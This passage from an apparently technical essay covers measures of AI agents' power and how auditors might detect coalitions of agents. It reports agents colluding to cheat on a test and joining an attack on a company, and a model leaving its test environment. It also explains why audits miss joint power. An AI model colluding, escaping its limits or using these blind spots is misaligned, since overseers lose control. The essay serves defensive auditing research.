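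Even a share of responsibility has meaning only within one model. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) warns against comparing its Shapley-based values across games. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that shares in teams of AI agents depend on whether researchers remove an agent or replace its model with another. The assumption about absent agents therefore matters here too.

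### POWER: the value of an agent's options

Empowerment in bits doesn't measure what is at stake, however we divide it among the members. A lamp switch and the switch for a patient's ventilator each provide 1 bit. Measures based on reward include the stakes.

One of these is POWER, the average of attainable value over many goals, which *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* prefers to empowerment. A reward function R represents a goal by assigning a reward to every state. For an agent in state s,

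POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect under R, with later rewards discounted by γ per step. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 0.5. If it can move to any of k states and stay there, its POWER is the average value of the largest of k random numbers, which is k/(k + 1). That is 0.67 for two states, 0.89 for eight and 0.94 for 16. Empowerment rises by one bit whenever the number of states doubles, but POWER levels off because an agent with many good options gains little from more.

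POWER also includes rewards received along the way. Suppose a traveller stops at one of two towns and ends in one of two cities. If each town has a road to a different city, choosing the town also fixes the city. If both towns have roads to both cities, the traveller can choose the best town and the best city separately. Empowerment over the final city is 1 bit in both cases. With random rewards for each stop, the best route's total reward averages 1.23 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses similar examples against empowerment, though it acknowledges that measuring influence over the whole path might solve the problem.

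Like goal attainment power, POWER depends on the choice of goals. If the only goal is to be in a dead end, an agent trapped there has the highest possible POWER. Tarsney (2025) similarly proves in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that, under several definitions of power, we can't always rank an agent's options by power without information about its goals. The ranking is more useful when an option offers nearly absolute power, since an agent that can bring about almost anything can achieve almost any goal.

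### POWER when other agents are playing

Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner extended POWER to several agents in a forum post under their usernames, midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. Each player i privately learns its own goal tᵢ, and all players then act at once. If σ describes how everyone chooses their actions, then

POWER(i,σ) = average over tᵢ of [max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)],

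where fᵢ is the reward that player i expects from action aᵢ if the others follow σ.

Their main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. The players' POWERs then add up to at least c, because each player's best action earns at least as much as what the player actually does, and the actual rewards add up to c. The POWERs add up to exactly c only if σ is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

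For example, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the choices match and loses one to the second if they don't. Suppose both always choose heads. The first player already gains 1 point per round, and the second could gain 1 by switching to tails, so their POWERs add up to 2 although their points always add up to 0. If both flip fair coins, neither can expect to gain anything by changing, so their POWERs add up to 0. The excess in the first case comes from adding two best cases that can't both happen, as it does when we add up empowerments that each assume a different partner.

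midco and TurnTrout conclude that power becomes scarcer as players improve. A player who stops making mistakes gains no POWER, but takes away other players' opportunities to exploit those mistakes. Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments that total POWER is then highest when everyone plays badly, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner replied that the larger total is real, because bad play does leave opponents with more opportunities, and that forcing the shares to a constant sum would hide this. The reply is sound if the total measures missed opportunities. It would be a mistake to treat the total as the group's power, since the two players in the coin game can't increase their combined points at all.

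In constant-sum games, one player's gain is always another's loss. For goals that conflict only partly, Stavrianos describes scarcity as a conjecture. At the other extreme, midco and TurnTrout suspect that players with identical rewards can all have as much POWER as if the others did exactly what they wanted. This can't be true of every equilibrium. Suppose two people each get a reward of 1 if the two-key vault opens. If neither turns a key, neither can gain by turning one alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which both have a POWER of 0. Together they could open the vault, but to account for this, the definition would have to let a coalition choose its members' actions jointly.

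Turner's post with Stavrianos treats reward functions as goals, and Turner has since added a warning to it. In AI training, a reward changes the system's behaviour, but the trained system doesn't necessarily want the reward. A list of training rewards is therefore not a reliable list of the goals an AI system might pursue.

### How much one agent could harm another

POWER measures what an agent could gain for itself. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much one agent could cost another. The one-step adversarial power of agent j over agent i is

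Uᵢ(usual policies) − min over aⱼ of Uᵢ(j takes aⱼ now, then everyone follows their usual policy),

where Uᵢ is the total reward that agent i expects. It is the damage j could do by acting against i for a single step. On this measure, the ventilator switch gives far more power over the patient than the lamp switch does.

Adversarial power only counts influence that affects i's reward. If a robot can paint a wall any of eight colours and nobody cares which, it has 3 bits of empowerment over the wall but no adversarial power. It also has no adversarial power if all its actions harm a person equally, because the measure compares actions only with one another. Li and Dennis acknowledge that this is counterintuitive.

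They use the measure to discourage agents from depending too much on each other. Each agent maximises its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it, where λ sets the importance of avoiding dependence. In one of their games, two players each earn 3 if both choose X, but either could choose Z instead and leave the other with nothing. Choosing Y guarantees a player 2. X is therefore worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so players choose Y once λ exceeds one third.

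The same trade-off arises when workers choose between an assembly line and separate workbenches. Suppose three workers share their output, which is 6 units on the line and 3 at separate benches. Any worker can stop the whole line, but a worker who stops at a bench reduces the group's output by only 1 unit. The line is worth 6 − 6λ and the benches are worth 3 − λ, so the workers should leave the line if λ exceeds 0.6.

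Li and Dennis apply the penalty in every state, including those normal play never reaches. If it applied only at the start, one worker's sabotage would put the team in a state with no penalty, and the others would go back to the fragile assembly line. They also prove that an equilibrium always exists. In experiments based on *Overcooked*, agents trained with the penalty gave one another less power than agents trained only for the task.

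Because the measure covers one agent and one step, it leaves out harm that requires several steps or several agents. Suppose either of two operators can stop a chemical leak, and both normally would. If only one does nothing, the other stops the leak, so each has zero adversarial power over the people living nearby, even though the damage could be enormous if both did nothing. With more than two agents, Li and Dennis average the power that each of the others has separately, so the penalty here is still zero. A coalition version would let all the members of S deviate at once and would use the worst result for agent i. Each operator alone would then score zero, and the pair would score the full damage.

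## Whether collective power can be detected in working AI systems

Coalition scores are easy to work out for two operators and a chemical leak, because we know who is involved and what each can do. With AI agents, even the people running the system may not know which agents can affect one another. Greenblatt (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was running in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a test, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

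Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied a harmless version of this on a small scale in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They cite a taxonomy of multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues that lists collusion as one of the main ways such systems fail. In their experiment, four language-model agents each get a short arithmetic task and access to a store where they can save notes. Two of the tasks are halves of one problem. For example, one agent must add the digits of 659838 and the other those of 861298, and both must report the product of the two sums. Neither can see the other's number, and no prompt mentions other agents or reveals that all four share the store. The pair can succeed only if each agent saves its own sum and finds its partner's. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both agents answered correctly in 48 of 50 runs.

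### Choosing what to score

This pair's joint score depends on which outcome an auditor chooses. If the outcome is the two submitted numbers, the pair scores highly even when its members can't communicate, because each agent can submit any number it likes. If the outcome is whether both answers are right, the score depends on the shared store. Assuming the pair could also fail whenever it chose to, a success rate of 48 in 50 corresponds to about 0.88 bits. When Abrahamsson and colleagues gave every agent a private store with the same interface, joint success fell to 0 in 50, or 0 bits.

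As with the two-key vault, each agent's individual score depends on its partner. It is 0 if the partner never opens the store, and close to 1 bit if the partner saves its own sum and looks for the other. Either of the two agents outside the pair could also spoil both answers if it were hostile, because saving a note under an existing name replaces the old one and notes don't show who wrote them.

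The horizon has to be long enough for the agents' plan to work. Here the quickest plan takes three steps: each agent saves its sum, reads its partner's sum, and submits the product. With a horizon of two steps, the pair would score 0.

A longer horizon can also reveal conflict. In forum posts from 2022, Harris calculated POWER, the average value an agent can attain over many goals, for a simulated human and a simulated AI in a 31-cell maze. The human first learned the best policy for each of many random goals. The AI then learned the best reply to each policy, and the human couldn't adapt to the AI. Although their goals were unrelated, the human tended to have less POWER when the AI was in a position with more options.

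Harris then added a rule that the human and the AI can't occupy the same cell. When the agents cared mainly about the near future, the rule reduced the conflict between their interests, because both had more POWER when they kept apart. When they cared about the distant future, the rule made the conflict worse, because the AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Signs of this option appeared abruptly as Harris lengthened the horizon, so an auditor who tested only slightly shorter horizons would have had no warning. Harris presents these results as examples rather than a systematic study. The experiments also measure each agent's POWER separately, so they don't test whether a coalition has power that its members lack.

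### How quickly the calculation grows

Two agents in the maze have 961 (31²) joint positions, and ten would have about 800 trillion. The number of joint actions grows in the same way. The table counts joint actions for agents that choose among four operations at each step, as in the store experiment (list the notes, read one, save one or submit an answer). The counts don't include differences in what the agents write.

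| Agents | Coalitions | Joint actions in one step | Joint sequences over three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 64 |
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 15 | 256 | 16.8 million |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1.05 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The agents in the experiment could take up to 20 steps and write any text, so nobody can calculate the group's capacity by trying every possible sequence of actions.

Looking only at small coalitions still leaves many groups to test. Among 1,200 agents there are 719,400 pairs and about 287 million groups of three. At one second per test, checking every group of three would take about nine years. An auditor therefore needs some other reason to suspect particular agents, such as a folder they share.

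### Estimating influence from logs

Song and colleagues avoid the enumeration by estimating effective empowerment from logs. They tested the method on puzzles and on four language models doing tasks on simulated websites. In three of the four kinds of site, models with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. Across all the sites together, the correlation was only 0.39.

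One test comes close to detecting a gain in power. The agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs. Without prior information that logging in was important, the method gave typing valid login details an average score of 0.27 bits and invalid attempts an average of −0.09. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error.

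Most of this difference came from the password. Typing a valid username did not score significantly higher than typing an invalid one, presumably because a username does nothing until the password follows. This suggests a problem with scoring each action separately when agents work as a team. If one agent entered the username and another the password, the second would get nearly all the credit, although neither could have logged in without the other.

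The same method could in principle score a team by treating all the agents' actions at each step as one action, but it would need much more data. Song and colleagues used 1,600 recorded runs for one agent on a 4 × 4 grid, although about half of the data was usually enough for a stable estimate. Large amounts of influence are also hard to establish this way. The method trains a network to pick the true future out of K candidates, and the lower bound it optimises can't exceed log₂ K bits. With 256 candidates the limit is 8 bits, which is too low for ten agents that each control a separate on/off switch and so have 10 bits of influence together.

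Asking a language model to estimate empowerment from the logs is no substitute for calculating it. When Song and colleagues gave a model the definition of empowerment and a summary of the data, its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high.

### Information that only the group carries

Another approach looks for information that a group carries and its members don't. It uses partial information decomposition, which divides what two sources reveal about a target into four parts:

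I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either source alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. In the staircase lamp example, all the information is synergistic if both people flip their switches at random.

Most cases are less clear. Mutual information provides only three equations for these four unknowns, so we have to define one of them ourselves. Suppose two people each toss a coin to decide whether to turn a key in the two-key lock. Knowing one person's choice gives 0.31 bits of information about whether the vault opens, and knowing both choices gives 0.81. A common definition sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the individual amounts, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. If we instead set the redundancy to zero because the two people chose independently, the synergy is 0.19 bits.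 Synergy minus redundancy is 0.19 bits under either definition, because it equals the joint information minus the sum of the individual amounts.

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. They acknowledge that the theory leaves open what counts as a part, which outcome or timescale to use, and how to define redundancy. With six or more sources, the full decomposition has too many terms to compute.

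The main experiment on teams of language models is in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025). Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guess a number, and their guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents aren't told the size of the group or each other's guesses, only whether the total was too high or too low after each round. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they have to settle into different roles.

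Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had an invented personality, and 200 in which the agents also had to think about what the others might do. One of the tests compares how well the group's error predicts its own next value with how well the individual guesses predict it:

S = I(Vₜ;Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ;Vₜ₊₁), summed over agents k.

V is the group's error and Xₖ is agent k's guess, adjusted for the target. A positive score means that the whole predicts more than the sum of its parts. The score was slightly but significantly positive under all three instructions. Only the groups told to think about the others showed stable coordination, meaning that the guesses of any three agents helped to predict the group's next error. How often groups found the target didn't differ significantly between the three instructions.

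This is evidence about groups in general rather than any particular group. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a significant result individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance at that threshold. The effect appears when hundreds of groups are combined, so an auditor testing one suspicious team would probably learn nothing.

Riedl's other tests examine two or three agents at a time, because larger combinations need more data than a short game provides, so they can miss synergy among more agents. Suppose ten people each have a switch for the same lamp and decide at random whether to flip it. Knowing what all ten did is enough to predict whether the lamp changes, but knowing what only nine did doesn't help at all. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) has the same limitation, because it looks for groups of agents whose internal representations share information by comparing agents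 in pairs. Its method also can't distinguish agents that are interacting from agents that are merely responding to the same input.

All of these tests measure how well a group's current behaviour predicts something, not what the group could bring about. The behaviour of Riedl's agents could predict their next error very well even if the agents had no influence outside the game.

### Why agents that don't coordinate may still have joint power

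The store experiment shows that agents' behaviour can greatly understate their capacity. When the instructions told GPT-6 Astra agents to "check your workspace again before submitting", at least one agent read another's note in all 50 runs. Without that instruction, this happened in only 1 of 50 runs. The agents still looked at the store when they started, but it was empty then, and they didn't look again after their partners had saved something.

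Joint success requires such a reading, so the pair succeeded in at most 1 run in 50, which corresponds to about 0.01 bits. But the model, the tools and the store hadn't changed, and the pair could still have solved the problem if its members had looked again, so its joint capacity was the same. An auditor who saw only the runs without the clause would have concluded that the agents had almost no joint influence.

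Other models failed to coordinate at a different step. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never read another agent's note in 50 runs, while OpenAI's much smaller GPT-5 nano did so in 45 of 49. Most of the variation came from whether agents saved their results. Once a note from another agent was visible, some agent read it in 493 of 501 runs. When four models were given a store that already contained the partner's number, all four retrieved it. A model that never coordinates in normal use may therefore start as soon as one other agent saves something it can read.

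To find power that agents aren't using, someone has to make them act differently and see what happens. Li and Dennis did this for pairs of agents in a version of *Overcooked*. Two cooks can make nine soups if one of them uses a shared pot, but the other cook can then ruin the soup with a single wrong ingredient. They can make eight if both use their own pots, which are further away. In a second version the ingredients are chemicals, and a wrong one causes an explosion that loses the cooks 100,000 points.

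Li and Dennis compared ordinary training with two methods that discourage dependence. One occasionally replaces a partner's action with a harmful one during training. The other subtracts their penalty on power from the reward at each step. In the table, power is the reward a partner could destroy in one step, summed over all steps of a game.

| Version and training | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
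|---|---|---|---|
| Soup: task only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Soup: occasional sabotage | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Soup: penalty on power | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Chemicals: task only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Chemicals: occasional sabotage | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Chemicals: penalty on power | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

The penalty reduced task reward by about 10% in both the soup and chemicals versions. It reduced power by about 60% with soup and by a factor of at least 1,000 with chemicals. Occasional sabotage failed with chemicals because the agents met it only about once in 10,000 steps, too rarely to learn from it.

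The most useful comparison for detection is between the teams with chemicals. The team trained only for the task had the higher reward, and nothing in its normal play suggested that one wrong move could lose 100,000 points. Li and Dennis could measure this power because they could return the simulation to the same moment and try a different action. They had to consider only six actions by one partner, whereas three agents with six actions each would have about 470 billion joint plans over five steps.

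### Copies of one model

Many deployed agents are copies of the same model. A shared signal can raise a group's capacity, but copies might not need to be sent one, because each can in effect predict the others if they all respond to a situation in the same way.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions where players succeed by giving the same answer without communicating. Models often matched or outperformed people, though they did worse when the obvious answer depended on culture. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better because their answers varied less. More reasoning didn't help, and one model often reasoned at length and then picked the first option listed.

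*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model that were told they were playing a copy. In most kinds of two-player game, they did better than a game-theoretic baseline for players who can't communicate. They were much less reliable in teams, and copies of open-weight models did worse than the baseline in games where the players had to choose different actions. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), coordination got worse when the players were told in the prompt that the same model was playing both roles.

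Copies can give matching answers without gaining capacity. Suppose two copies use the display that shows a number from 1 to 16 only if both name it. If both always say 7, they always match, but the display never changes and so carries no information. The mutual information between their actions is also zero, so a test based on it would detect no coordination. To control the display, the copies need a varying signal that both can see, such as the date, and a common rule for turning it into a number. Shared weights could supply the rule, and a shared input could supply the signal. This is an inference, since none of these three studies measured joint capacity. The evidence for shared memory is more direct, because joint success disappeared when Abrahamsson and colleagues made the memory private.

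Tests of synergy also miss collective power held by copies. Riedl and Rosas point out that identical, synchronised parts can carry only redundant information. For example, three copies that vote as a bloc show no synergy, because any one vote reveals the result. Yet the three together control the result completely, even though no copy could change it by switching its own vote.

### False alarms and misses

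Agents can score highly on empowerment without achieving anything. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that exchange arbitrary messages. If each agent reliably repeats whichever of 1,024 symbols it receives, its partner has 10 bits of influence over what it hears back, but neither has done anything useful. In the more realistic customer-service tasks that Song and colleagues studied, the weaker models invented many different tool calls, each of which produced its own error message. These models had higher effective empowerment than a better model.

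Whether an alarm is false can depend on the purpose of the audit. On the simulated version of Reddit, one model had high effective empowerment but completed few tasks, because in about 40% of its runs it left the test environment for outside websites. Song and colleagues treat this as a flaw in empowerment as a measure of skill, but it would be the most important result in the study for someone checking whether agents stay within their limits.

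Counting contacts between agents also produces false alarms. In one run of the store experiment, two agents with unrelated tasks both saved a result under the name "eighth_term". One then read the other's number, noted that it was wrong and submitted its own. The run would have counted as cross-agent access even if the pair had never exchanged anything. When a second researcher repeated the experiment with different wording, most contacts between GPT-5 nano agents were accidents like this. Software faults can hide contacts. In the same researcher's attempt to reproduce the original results, 49 of GPT-5.4's 50 runs failed because the program couldn't accept its replies, so the model's behaviour remained unknown.

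Looking for power by removing one agent at a time misses agents that can replace each other, like the two operators who can each stop a chemical leak.

Power over people is harder still to detect. Suppose five assistants each advise a different member of a committee of nine, and every member follows the advice. No assistant can pass a motion alone if the other members vote no, but together the five can. The logs would contain five ordinary conversations. An auditor would calculate a joint score of 1 bit only if they counted the committee's vote as part of the outcome and had a good model of how people respond to advice. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture influence over the beliefs and decisions of others.

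### What a joint audit could add

An auditor who tested each agent in the store experiment separately would find that none could solve the shared problem. That finding would be true but misleading, because separate tests don't show what the agents can do together, just as testing each holder of a vault key alone doesn't show whether the group can open the vault.

A joint audit could start from an outcome that would matter if it went wrong, such as whether a payment leaves an account. The next step would be to list what the agents share, including folders, caches, memory, models and the people they talk to. This narrows the search. If 20 of 1,200 agents use the same cache, they form 190 pairs instead of 719,400. The auditor could then run the suspected coalition under several conditions:

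1. Let the agents work normally, and record how often the outcome occurs.
2. Repeat the runs with the shared channel made private, to see whether the outcome depends on it.
3. Change ordinary instructions, or leave a useful note in the shared channel, to see whether coordination appears.
4. In a sandbox, tell the agents about each other and ask them to bring the outcome about.
5. Repeat the fourth test with smaller coalitions, keeping the behaviour of everyone outside them the same.

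Abrahamsson and colleagues used versions of the first three. The fourth is closest to measuring capacity, because it doesn't depend on the agents discovering one another. The fifth shows whether the power belongs to the group or to one of its members.

The tests can establish a lower limit on the coalition's power but not an upper one, because agents that fail may not have found the right plan or may have chosen not to try. Where an upper limit matters more, it may be easier to remove the means of coordination than to measure its effects. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend keeping agents' storage separate and logging whatever they do share. In their experiment, separating storage ended joint success, though it wouldn't stop copies that can coordinate through what they already have in common.
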